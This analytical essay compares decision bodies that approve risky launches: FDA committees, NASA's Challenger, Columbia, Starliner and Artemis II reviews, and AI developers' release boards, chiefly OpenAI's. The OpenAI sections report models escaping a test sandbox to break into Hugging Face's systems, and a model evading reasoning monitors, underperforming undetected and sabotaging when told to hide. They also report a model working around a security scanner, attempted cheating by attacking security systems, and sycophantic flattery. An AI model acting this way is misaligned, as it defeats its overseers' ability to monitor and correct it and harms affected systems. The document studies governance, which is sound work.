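Voting simultaneously does little good if the executive has already announced a verdict during the discussion. Urfalino and Costa say the FDA wants members to share their reasons but reach their own judgments. An executive could likewise present facts and ask questions, but withhold a verdict until everyone has voted. Letting the executive vote last is a weaker remedy, because the first reviewer to vote could still set off the same run of votes.

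Simultaneous voting doesn't protect a reviewer who expects the executive to see afterwards how each person voted. FDA committee members don't work for the agency, so the studies of these committees provide little evidence about how people vote in front of their boss. The Management Science study suggests that members of a permanent committee inside an organisation may have more to lose by disagreeing, which could make simultaneous voting more valuable there, but the study did not test this.

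A developer could take both a secret vote and a named one. The University of Michigan's law faculty does this in tenure decisions, taking a secret poll before it discusses the case and votes openly. On a release review, the secret poll would reveal any doubts before anyone has to admit to having them, and the named vote would still make members answer for their decision. The developer could also send the names to someone who has no control over the reviewers' pay or promotion. In a body of five, though, an executive could probably guess who had cast the only no in a secret poll.

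## Launch reviews: burden of proof, schedule pressure and reporting lines

In 1986 and 2003, engineers working on NASA's space shuttle had doubts that never reached the people in charge, and seven astronauts died each time. NASA later gave some reviewers their own chain of command and created a formal route for dissent. Two recent decisions, on Boeing's Starliner capsule and on the Artemis II flight around the Moon, tested those changes.

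### Who says go

NASA's *Crew Transportation System Certification of Flight Readiness Plan* (2021) sets out the procedure for the capsules that Boeing and SpaceX build and operate. The company first certifies that its spacecraft is ready. NASA's offices then check the evidence for the parts they cover, and each endorses it or files an exception for unfinished work. The manager of the commercial crew programme chairs one review, then takes a recommendation to a second review under the head of space operations.

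That second board has ten members besides its chair and secretary, including NASA's chief engineer, chief medical officer and chief safety officer, and the directors of three NASA centres. The company's own manager is also a member, though a research ethics board would have to exclude someone with that kind of stake.

At the end, the chair polls the members. The chair must consider their answers but doesn't have to follow the majority. A "no go" can lead to another meeting, called a delta review, as NASASpaceflight (2020) explained before SpaceX's first crewed flight. Board members sign a certificate of readiness, and NASA and the company make a joint decision at a final review closer to launch.

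These reviews do sometimes delay a flight. *Getting to "Yes"* (Kohut and Cohen, 2013) describes a problem with a small plug in a valve on the shuttle Endeavour. In February 2009, managers ended a long review without approving the next shuttle flight because they wanted more evidence that a broken plug would do no harm. That flight launched in March.

### Judging from a few disasters

Successes like that one get little attention. Most of the public record comes from inquiries into failures. The investigators knew the outcome, and knowing it can make a warning look clearer than it did at the time. Nobody appears to have published a count of how often NASA launched over objections or delayed because of them.

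The inquiries into the two shuttle disasters are better evidence of how objections get lost than of how often they are right. It is hard to judge how much weight an objection deserves without knowing on how many of the shuttle's 135 flights engineers raised serious objections. If they objected on 20 flights, including the two that ended in disaster, an objection meant a 10% chance of disaster. If they objected on 100, including those two, it meant a 2% chance, barely above the overall rate of 1.5%.

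### The night before Challenger

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints in the space shuttle Challenger's two booster rockets. On January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, learned that the temperature at the next morning's launch was forecast to be about 26°F (−3°C). They feared that cold, stiff rubber would seal too slowly to hold back the hot gas. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* uses testimony to reconstruct what happened next.

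At 8:45 that evening, the engineers presented their case by telephone to NASA managers at the Kennedy Space Center and at the Marshall Space Flight Center, which ran the booster project. On the coldest launch so far, with the O-rings at 53°F (12°C), soot had got past the first of two seals. Thiokol's head of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended not launching below 53°F.

The NASA managers objected, and some of their points were reasonable. Soot had also got past a seal on a flight at 75°F, and the engineer Roger Boisjoly couldn't quantify his concern when asked. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, complained that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch. By his own account, he said the rule might keep the shuttle on the ground until April. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch if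 Thiokol was against it.

Thiokol therefore had something close to a veto. Its managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, used a sketch and photographs of the soot to argue against launching, and stopped when they felt nobody was listening. Boisjoly later testified that no engineer in the room spoke in favour of launching. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager, said it was time for a management decision and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund and two other managers then agreed to recommend the launch.

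When the call resumed, one of the four read out the company's new position. A NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Challenger launched the next morning and broke up 73 seconds into the flight.

### Proof of safety and proof of danger

Lund had always had to show NASA that his boosters were ready to fly, but he told the commission that on that night "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready."

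The change matters a great deal when the evidence is unclear. Suppose everyone thinks the seals are 60% likely to hold, and NASA wants 90% confidence in whatever Thiokol has to prove. If Thiokol has to prove that the launch is safe, 60% is not enough and the shuttle stays on the ground. If Thiokol has to prove that the launch is dangerous, a 40% chance of failure is not enough and the shuttle flies. The change has lowered the confidence required for a launch from 90% to just over 10%, without any new evidence about the seals.

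Proof of danger may also be impossible to get. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that he could never have proved the joints would fail, because five of them held even on Challenger's last flight.

Thiokol's engineers could have made a stronger case from data they already had. On the call, people compared only the flights with damaged seals, which had taken place in both warm and cold weather. The Rogers Commission looked at all the flights and found heat damage to seals on all four at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance of all four cold flights being among the seven with damage would be well under 1%. A team with a week to prepare might have noticed this, but the engineers had an afternoon. Under the usual burden of proof, they would not have needed this evidence.

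Something similar happened over ice on the launch pad. Rockwell, which built the orbiter, had never seen a launch in such conditions. One of its vice presidents testified that he told NASA that Rockwell "cannot assure that it is safe to fly." Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme, did not take this as advice against launching, and approved the launch. The ice did not cause the accident, but the commission thought NASA again seemed to be asking for proof that launching was unsafe. However, it also found Rockwell's advice ambiguous. A poll that accepted only "go" or "no go" would have forced Rockwell to take a clear position.

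### Where the objection stopped

Mulloy and his manager, Stanley Reinartz, treated the seals as a problem for the booster project to settle.

| Official | What he knew before the launch |
|---|---|
| Mulloy, booster project manager | Took part in the whole call |
| Reinartz, manager of Marshall's shuttle work | Took part in the whole call |
| William Lucas, director of Marshall | Heard that Thiokol had raised a concern and then resolved it |
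| Aldrich, shuttle programme manager | Nothing about the objection |
| Gene Thomas, launch director | Nothing about the objection |
| Jesse Moore, NASA's head of space flight | Nothing about the objection |

Mulloy telephoned Aldrich at about 11:30 that night to discuss the ships that would recover the boosters, but didn't mention the seals. He testified that he had no reason to involve Aldrich because the launch broke no written rule. Thomas said he would not have launched if he had known.

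Moore, Aldrich and Thomas had not learned of the O-ring problems from the formal reviews either. A formal constraint on launches had been in force since July 1985 because of O-ring damage, but Mulloy had waived it six times in a row. The three men did not know about the constraint or the waivers, and the readiness papers for Challenger did not mention the problems.

The commission blamed this habit of handling serious problems internally. It also concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their position, against their engineers' views, "to accommodate a major customer."

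Ten years later, the sociologist Diane Vaughan offered a different explanation in her book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, which Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* discusses. She argued that engineers and managers had examined damaged seals for years and decided that the damage was acceptable, and that each safe landing made it easier to accept the next case. She called this the normalization of deviance. In her account, the managers followed their usual rules the night before the launch, including asking for hard numbers, and had not knowingly gambled with the crew's lives to keep to a schedule.

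Some of the testimony supports her. Mulloy believed he was within the rules, and even Boisjoly had been comfortable with flying in warmer weather. The commission's history of the joint describes managers coming to treat its flaw as an acceptable risk. But Lund remembered NASA making a demand it had never made before, which counts against the idea that the night was routine. Both explanations could be partly right.

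The two explanations suggest different remedies, though. If the managers gave in to pressure, NASA could protect or replace them. If everyone involved had learned to accept damaged seals, their replacements would probably learn the same thing, so NASA would need reviewers who had no part in the earlier decisions.

### The pictures of Columbia

On January 16, 2003, a piece of foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. Analysts noticed it on film the next day. Over the following days, engineers and their managers made three requests for the military to photograph the wing in orbit, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003).

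Defence officials had started to look into the request for pictures when Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, asked several managers whether they had a "requirement" for them. They said no, and she did not ask the engineers who were analysing the strike. NASA withdrew the request within 90 minutes of making it. The board found notes recording Ham's view that, even if the pictures showed damage, nothing could be done about it.

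A manager told the engineers that NASA would seek pictures only if they had a "mandatory need." The engineers wanted the pictures to find out whether the damage was serious, but first had to show that it was serious enough to justify them. The board found that NASA had again asked its engineers to prove that there was danger.

Taking pictures to check for damage would mainly have used some of the crew's time and delayed experiments, and it might have saved the crew. NASA later worked out that it could have rushed another shuttle, Atlantis, into orbit before Columbia's air ran out. The board called this plan challenging but feasible if managers had known about the damage within a week. If there was a 1% chance of fatal damage and a 50% chance that a rescue would work, the pictures would have offered a 1 in 200 chance of saving seven people, which seems well worth a few lost experiments.

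On January 24, however, the engineers themselves reported that the strike did not threaten the flight, so the managers did not ignore a clear warning. The engineers had relied on a computer tool designed for much smaller debris, and discounted its prediction of deep damage. Several still wanted pictures. Rodney Rocha, one of the team's leaders, wrote an email calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible," but never sent it because he didn't want to go over his managers' heads. Others told the board that they had feared ridicule. Columbia broke up on its way home on February 1.

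NASA's safety staff, whose job was to raise such concerns, attended the meetings but asked few questions. NASA's most senior safety official let the shuttle's managers decide whether to get pictures.

The board thought these staff depended too heavily on the programmes they were supposed to check. After Challenger, the Rogers Commission had called for an independent safety office. NASA set one up at its headquarters but gave it no direct authority, and the safety offices at NASA's centres still got most of their money from the programmes they oversaw. Congress's auditors warned about this in 1990. At the Johnson Space Center, one official had four overlapping safety roles for the shuttle programme, the centre and headquarters. Commercial ethics boards have a similar problem, because their income comes from the companies they review.

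Schedules and budgets added to the pressure on the shuttle programme. A task force had warned in 2002 that the timetable for building the International Space Station was straining the programme. John Logsdon, a member of the board, told PBS that the programme's budget and workforce had each shrunk by 40% during the 1990s.

### An authority outside the programme

The board did not think replacing the managers would solve the problem, so it recommended an independent technical authority, a group of engineers who would set technical requirements and decide on every waiver. NASA headquarters would fund the group directly, and the group would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Under that arrangement, Mulloy could not have waived the constraint on the boosters he managed.

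The US Navy already separated these roles in its submarine and nuclear reactor programmes. Its reactors had run for a combined 5,500 years without a reactor accident. The reactor programme's leaders also tell managers to examine the case critically themselves if nobody presents a minority opinion.

The board supported the idea with one set of numbers. The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit, independently checks rockets for the US Air Force from design to launch. Those rockets failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. The board credited the checks with greatly reducing engineering errors. But the Air Force may also have bought better-proven rockets or spent more on each launch, so the checks may explain only part of the difference. The figures also don't show how many safe launches the checks delayed.

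In 2002, a task force had proposed a stronger arrangement in which an independent safety body would hold one of three "keys" to a launch and could stop any flight by refusing to turn it. The Columbia board considered this imperfect but agreed that an independent body should be able to halt launch preparations.

NASA now has technical authorities for engineering, safety and health, who sit on the review boards and can report concerns outside the programme. But they are only some of the people polled, and they supply many of the experts who work in the programme's own offices, so they are not fully separate from the programme.

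The formal dissent procedure makes up for some of this. Under NASA's plan for commercial crews, a member who disagrees with a decision can support it anyway or file a formal dissent. Anyone in the programme, however junior, can file one. The chair must then take the decision to more senior managers. The chair and someone from the dissenter's organisation present the facts they agree on, then each side's case. If the chair decides to go ahead, the dissent goes on the record, and the dissenter can appeal as far as NASA's Administrator.

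This dissent process would have helped in 1986 and 2003. A formal dissent about the O-rings would have had to go beyond Marshall, and Rocha would have had official permission to go over his managers' heads. The process still depends on someone being willing to put their name to an objection, and the final appeal goes to an official who is responsible for NASA's schedule as well as its safety.

### Starliner

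NASA had these rules in place when it launched two astronauts on Starliner's first crewed flight on June 5, 2024. The astronauts expected to be away for one or two weeks. As the capsule approached the International Space Station, several of its thrusters failed.

Boeing believed Starliner could still bring the crew home safely. NASA's managers were less sure, because they could not predict how the thrusters would behave on the way back. In August they decided to send the capsule home empty. It landed safely in September, after 93 days in space, and the astronauts returned in a SpaceX capsule about nine months after launch.

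NASA required proof of safety this time, and Boeing, which wanted to proceed, lost the argument. The safe landing does not prove Boeing right, since a capsule with a substantial chance of failure will still usually land safely. But NASA had an unusually easy alternative because another capsule was available. A false rejection would mean extra expense, months of the astronauts' time and some embarrassment for Boeing. In the formula for required confidence, a smaller loss from a false rejection raises the confidence needed for approval. The managers of Challenger and Columbia saw no such alternative, although Challenger's managers could have waited for warmer weather.

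The earlier decision to launch Starliner with a crew looks worse. The capsule had already had problems on its uncrewed flights. In February 2026, NASA published a 311-page investigation that put the crewed flight in its most serious class of accident, along with Challenger and Columbia (Bloomberg Government's *Boeing Starliner Mishap Labeled One of Worst NASA Disasters* (2026)). NASA Administrator Jared Isaacman said in a statement, "While Boeing built Starliner, NASA accepted it and launched two astronauts to space" (quoted in NASA Watch's *Boeing Starliner* (2026)).

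In a letter to staff, Isaacman wrote that "the most troubling failure revealed by this investigation" was one of decision-making and leadership, not hardware. He promised "leadership accountability" but gave no details (*NASA chief classifies Starliner flight as "Type A" mishap*). Republic World's *'Technical Difficulties Apparent'* (2026) reports that the investigators also described communication breakdowns and unprofessional behaviour. So technical authorities and a right to dissent did not stop NASA from accepting a capsule with serious flaws. They may have improved the decision about the return, but NASA's own memory of two lost shuttles could explain that just as well.

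### The Artemis II heat shield

In 2022, NASA sent its Orion capsule around the Moon without a crew on the Artemis I mission. Chunks of the heat shield came off on the way back. According to Jatan.Space's *Moon Monday #257*, engineers concluded that gas had built up inside the shield because its material was not porous enough to let it escape. NASA decided to keep the existing shield for the crewed Artemis II mission and change the capsule's path through the atmosphere to limit the build-up.

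Schedule was one reason. A source told Scientific American that NASA knew it could make a different shield, but that fitting one would have caused further delay. NASA also argued that a new manufacturing process would bring its own uncertainty. This is a fair point, since the replacement might have had faults nobody yet understood.

The best-known critic was Charles Camarda, a former astronaut and NASA research scientist. He spent months trying to get the agency's leaders to listen, according to AccuWeather. As an outsider, he did not sit on the review boards.

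On January 8, 2026, Isaacman invited Camarda and another former astronaut, Danny Olivas, to meet NASA's heat shield experts. In *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns*, Camarda writes that Isaacman opened the meeting by saying the decision to fly was final, and that Camarda was not allowed to present his case. A reporter's account, quoted in Behind the Black's *Isaacman okays flying Artemis-2 manned, despite heat shield questions*, is more favorable to Isaacman, but in it he also began by saying he accepted the decision to fly. He hoped that talking to the experts would ease the two men's concerns.

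Camarda's dissent therefore reached the top of NASA, unlike that of the Thiokol engineers, but only after the Administrator had decided. NASA could explain the decision at the meeting, but Camarda had little chance to change it.

Olivas, who had served on the independent team that reviewed the damage, disagreed. He said NASA would not want to give its astronauts what he called "a deviant heat shield", but he believed the agency understood the problem well enough to fly (KQ2).

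His choice of word recalls Vaughan's theory, and NASA was indeed accepting a known flaw. But NASA also looked for the cause, changed the flight path and tested whether the structure under the shield could survive if large pieces came off, rather than relying only on an earlier safe landing. Those tests were an attempt to prove safety even in a bad case. Camarda replied that NASA still did not fully understand the risks, according to New Space Economy.

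Artemis II launched on April 1, 2026. A single flight can't settle the argument over its heat shield, because even if the shield had a 5% chance of failing, the crew would still come home safely 19 times out of 20.

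## The bodies inside AI developers that review releases

AI developers publish much less about who approves a new model than NASA does about its launch reviews. NASA publishes who sits on those reviews and how a member who objects can appeal. Among AI developers, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, gives the fullest account. A group of its employees gives advice, the chief executive or a deputy decides, and a committee of the nonprofit that controls the company can overturn the decision.

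### Six developers compared

Most developers' safety policies commit them to some internal and external oversight, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. The policies differ in who decides whether to release a model.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025 leaves release decisions to two people, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy. They report their decisions to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group with no financial stake in the company that elects some of its directors. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, also from 2025, relies on councils of senior staff, such as its AGI Safety Council, to approve the company's response when a model reaches a dangerous level of capability.

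Under Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework (2025), staff make a recommendation and executive officers or their delegates decide. Meta's Frontier AI Framework (2025) has reviewers from several fields assess the remaining risk before a leadership team decides. xAI's Risk Management Framework (2025) makes individual "risk owners" responsible for particular dangers instead of setting up a release committee.

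The table describes those 2025 documents, which the five companies may have revised since. It lists two bodies for OpenAI. Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the board-level one, gave the testimony mentioned in the last column.

| Body | Members | Who appoints them | Advisory or binding | Published voting rule | Known delays or refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Safety Advisory Group | Internal safety leaders | Chief executive or a deputy | Advisory | None; the chair settles the group's decisions | None in the framework |
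| OpenAI: Safety and Security Committee | Directors of the nonprofit, including Kolter | The nonprofit's board | Can stop a release | None in the framework | Two formal delays, in Kolter's testimony |
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The company | Binding | None in the policy; the two decide together | None in the policy |
| Google DeepMind | Councils of senior staff | The company | Approve the response to a dangerous capability | None in the policy | None in the policy |
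| Microsoft | Executive officers or delegates | The company | Binding | None in the policy | None in the policy |
| Meta | Leadership team, advised by reviewers | The company | Binding | None in the policy | None in the policy |
| xAI | Risk owners; no release committee named | The company | Not stated | None in the policy | None in the policy |

### OpenAI's advisory group

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three AI abilities that could lead to thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, helping with cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research.

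OpenAI's framework sets two thresholds for each ability, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it makes an existing danger significantly worse, and Critical if it creates a new kind of danger. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also needs them during development.

Before a release, OpenAI staff test the model and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, which the company describes as a team of safety leaders from across OpenAI. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold, and can ask for deeper tests if it is unsure. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a second report on how harm could occur, how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or say that the safeguards are not good enough and suggest better ones.

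OpenAI's leadership (the chief executive or someone he designates) makes the final decision. Leadership also appoints the group's members to one-year terms and chooses its chair, a role that is supposed to rotate. The chair makes any final decisions for the group, and OpenAI does not say how many members must agree. Leadership can decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster" under the framework.

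On paper, the burden of proof falls on those who say a model is safe. OpenAI says it will not release a High or Critical model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with laws in California and the European Union, says the company has sometimes treated a model as dangerous because it could not rule the danger out. By contrast, the night before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers were expected to prove that launching was unsafe.

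The same document requires a written reason for accepting the remaining risk, including foreseeable conditions in which that reason would no longer hold. The advisory group's recommendations inform this reasoning. In Europe, a third board, that of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, also oversees the process.

Other parts of the rules make approval easier. The advisory group must try to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". If another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and OpenAI must announce it and stay more protective than the other developer. Even so, the least careful company could affect how careful OpenAI has to be, which would make the unilateralist's curse worse.

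### The committee that can stop a release

OpenAI's board set up a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. Roth reported in *OpenAI has a new safety team* that Sam Altman, the chief executive, led it with the directors Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman. Altman was therefore helping to oversee decisions that he or his staff would make. The Verge reported that by September he had left the committee and OpenAI was turning it into an independent body chaired by Kolter. The Verge compared it with Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on what people may post. Unlike that board, which has no Meta directors, OpenAI's committee is made up of the company's own directors.

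The committee gained firmer powers in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that has to consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. Under agreements OpenAI reached with the attorneys general of California and Delaware about the change, the committee stays within the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, and can require safeguards or halt a release, even of a model that OpenAI's own risk limits would allow. On safety questions, the company's directors also have to put its mission ahead of shareholders' returns.

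Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, leadership makes the final decisions on releases, the committee can review them and the board can reverse them. So the committee has something like a veto, but a release doesn't need its approval. News reports sometimes overstate this power. Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026) credits the committee with "final authority" over releases.

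That difference matters if the committee reviews only some releases. Suppose leadership, like each of the seven hypothetical reviewers, approves 30% of unsafe models. If the committee independently reviewed every approval and had the same error rate, 9% of unsafe models would get through. If it reviewed one approval in four, about 25% would.

The best evidence that the committee uses its powers is Kolter's testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, in which he described two formal delays. This is stronger evidence than the wording of a policy because it describes actual events. But two delays could mean the committee is strict or lenient, depending on how many releases it reviewed. They would be 20% of ten releases but 2% of 100. The delays also don't show that the committee was right to be worried.

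### Paul Christiano and the critics

In September 2026, OpenAI added Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher, to the committee. He used to work at OpenAI, founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on keeping AI in line with human interests, and later advised the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) says he joined the boards of both the company and its nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation specifies that he is a full director of the nonprofit but attends the company's board as an observer without a vote.

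Christiano joined as a critic of the industry's direction. Jordan News reports his view that rapid AI development could soon create a real risk of people catastrophically and permanently losing control of AI. He said the industry, including OpenAI, was not on a path to reduce that risk to an acceptable level.

Critics say that OpenAI's nonprofit and company boards share too many directors. A director on both has to judge releases on the nonprofit's behalf while the company depends on those releases for income. Kolter is an exception because he sits only on the nonprofit's board and observes the company's, according to Longterm Wiki's *OpenAI Foundation*. Christiano's appointment gives the committee a second member in that position.

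The critics also object that the committee's members work part-time and have no staff of their own. Kolter, for instance, is a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. OpenAI says the committee governs safety and security across the whole organisation, including the company. The Preparedness Framework also entitles the committee to demand reports and information from leadership. This power is useful, but the members still need time to read the reports and someone to check them. NASA's safety office had a similar weakness after Challenger.

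### The dispute over the preparedness team

The advisory group relies on evidence that other employees prepare. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models and designed ways to contain them. OpenAI reportedly split the team's work among existing teams at the end of July and called this streamlining before selling shares to the public. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the report and OpenAI's reply.

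An OpenAI spokesperson denied the Financial Times story, saying, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw the story.

The two accounts largely agree about who does the work but disagree about whether those people still form a team. Constantin argued that no single team now had the whole picture. However, the person who oversees all three areas may have it. If the specialists talk mainly within their own areas, the advisory group could face a hidden profile, in which a cyber specialist knows some of the warning signs and a biologist knows others. Having one person oversee all three areas reduces that risk if she or the group asks the right questions. Neither account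 shows whether this has happened.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's rules got their hardest test so far in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra, the model OpenAI was preparing to release, was not involved. But on August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber abilities. It had reached that conclusion the night before, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

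On August 18, OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. It had also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The new monitoring added a computing overhead of about 20%, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

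OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, confirmed the Critical rating, the first OpenAI had given to any model. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. During one test, it found and used two previously unknown flaws. OpenAI also said it now believed its safeguards were good enough for release. It released GPT-6 Astra two days later, less than four weeks after the first warning.

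Some of the evidence for the safeguards was strong. In a test of jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to do something forbidden, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, OpenAI gave the models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Sol, tested without its usual safeguards, tried to cheat this way 56% of the time, while Astra never tried.

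OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with Astra, reports that the model was harder to monitor than Sol. OpenAI's monitors check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior. Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote there and less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without getting caught, and could sometimes carry out sabotage. OpenAI notes that these results came mostly from tests in which it told the model to hide, and that Astra broke safety rules less often than Sol overall.

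Careful reviewers could read this evidence and vote differently. One might focus on the drop of about four-fifths in the share of jailbreaks that got past the model's own refusals. Another might calculate that an attacker making ten independent attempts, each with an 8.5% chance of success, would succeed at least once 59% of the time. The attacker's actual chance depends on how similar the attempts are and how well the other safeguards catch the attacker. A third reviewer might ask whether OpenAI should rely on monitoring for a model that had become better at evading it.

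It is also unclear how closely OpenAI followed its framework. In 2025, it said it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. In its September 1 statement, OpenAI judged Astra under the Preparedness Framework and did not mention a new version. For Critical cyber abilities, the 2025 version says OpenAI should halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks, then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. On August 28, it restarted the large run, which was for later versions of Astra.

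OpenAI could argue that it specified the safeguards during the pause and so met the rule. The September 1 statement describes the safeguards but does not say when OpenAI chose them or who decided that a partial pause was enough.

The announcements of September 1 and 3 also do not explain what either review body did. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group should have assessed Astra's abilities and safeguards and made a recommendation, and leadership should have decided. Neither announcement mentions the group or the Safety and Security Committee, so readers cannot tell from them whether the group recommended release, whether anyone objected or whether the committee looked at the decision. The FDA, by contrast, would have published each adviser's vote. Christiano took no part in the review as a member, since OpenAI announced his appointment after the release.

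### More reviews, and earlier ones

OpenAI has since started to review models earlier. On September 28, it said it wanted structured safety documents before continuing any large reinforcement learning run. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says OpenAI is still writing the rules for them.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, divides a model's life into three stages: research, use by staff and release to the public. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or hold back the release. The Safety Advisory Group may check the decisions at each stage, and the Safety and Security Committee oversees them. The most detailed summary is a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*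 (2026).

The review before staff start using a model deserves as much attention as the one before public release. OpenAI keeps a model in an isolated environment during research, but once staff use it for their work, it can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. In a July 2026 post, OpenAI reported that a model had deliberately worked around a security scanner, and that the company had paused internal use of the model after incidents like this.

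A second review helps most when it has new evidence, such as the evidence produced by a period of staff use. Before a public release, OpenAI reviews the warnings its monitors raised while employees used the model. For its most capable models it also brings in outside testers, and some outside assessors have begun working inside the company.

The November rules also let any employee propose that OpenAI disclose a safety incident. If people disagree about publishing it, the advisory group decides. This could help, because an employee no longer needs a manager's support to raise the matter. But the group's members are still employees whom the company's leadership appointed.

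### A review that came too late

Microsoft and OpenAI used to share a Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to examine new models before release. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety researcher, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit that Microsoft had put a version of GPT-4 into Bing in India before the board had evaluated it. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that she was worried about the precedent, though she didn't think the model itself was very dangerous. She said the company needed safety processes that "we know are being followed reliably."

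Campbell joined OpenAI in 2021 and left in 2024, after it disbanded her team, according to NeuronFeed. This may have given her reasons to be critical of OpenAI, but when its lawyers questioned her, she agreed that in her "speculative opinion" its approach to safety was better than that of xAI, Musk's own AI company.

Changing the board's members would not have helped in this case, because people used the model before the board could judge it. A review body needs a way to stop anyone from releasing a model without its approval. NASA's readiness certificate does this for spaceflights. A software company could do it by keeping a model off public servers until the reviewers sign off.

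### Testers who thought something was off

OpenAI reviewed an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and released it on April 25, 2025. The update made the model flatter people and agree with them too readily, even when they were angry, mistaken or about to do something rash. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI explained what had happened in a post on May 2, 2025. The new version had done well in automated tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. But some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, and OpenAI's release process had no test for flattery. OpenAI released the version because of the positive test and trial results, despite the testers' concerns, and later said this was the wrong decision.

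The user trial was an especially poor guide here, because people often like being flattered. A larger trial would have produced the same misleading result and made it more convincing. The testers offered a different kind of evidence, but they couldn't quantify it, just as Boisjoly couldn't quantify his worry about the O-rings. The two cases differ greatly in seriousness, but in both, the people who decided gave a warning less weight because it was vague.

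OpenAI then changed its rules, saying it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release, even if the evidence was a matter of judgment and the user trials looked good. This moves some of the burden of proof back to those who want to release. But problems like flattery do not fit the three kinds of danger in the Preparedness Framework, so the Safety Advisory Group probably had no formal role in reviewing the update.

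### What other review bodies suggest about OpenAI's

Nobody appears to have measured how the makeup of these bodies affects which AI models developers release. The closest evidence comes from the drug committees, experiments and launch reviews, and it suggests several weaknesses in these bodies.

Every member of the Safety Advisory Group works for the company whose models it reviews. Pham-Kanter's estimate implies that the drug committee in the earlier example would have an 89% chance of voting favourably, up from 73%, if all nine members had ties only to the applicant. However, people who choose to work on safety may be more cautious than their colleagues. They also know the models far better than an outsider would, which is a good reason to listen to the group but not to treat it as independent.

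OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he designates, chooses the people who advise him on whether to release a model. The company's leadership could replace the whole advisory group within a year by letting members' terms run out, whereas Kennedy had to publicly dismiss 17 people to replace the vaccine committee. There is no evidence that OpenAI has let terms run out in order to replace the group, but a member who wants another term has a reason not to be difficult. The board-level committee is better protected because the nonprofit's board appoints its members.

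Christiano, who has expressed his doubts under his own name, looks like an authentic dissenter, the kind of critic who helped most in the experiments. How much he can do will depend on whether he sees the full test results and has enough time to study them.

How the advisory group handles dissent is less clear. In its framework, OpenAI says it will record the group's decision and reasoning, but does not mention recording a minority view. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, and can report suspected violations of the framework. But someone who thinks leadership followed every rule and still made a bad decision has no set way to appeal, whereas someone at NASA would.

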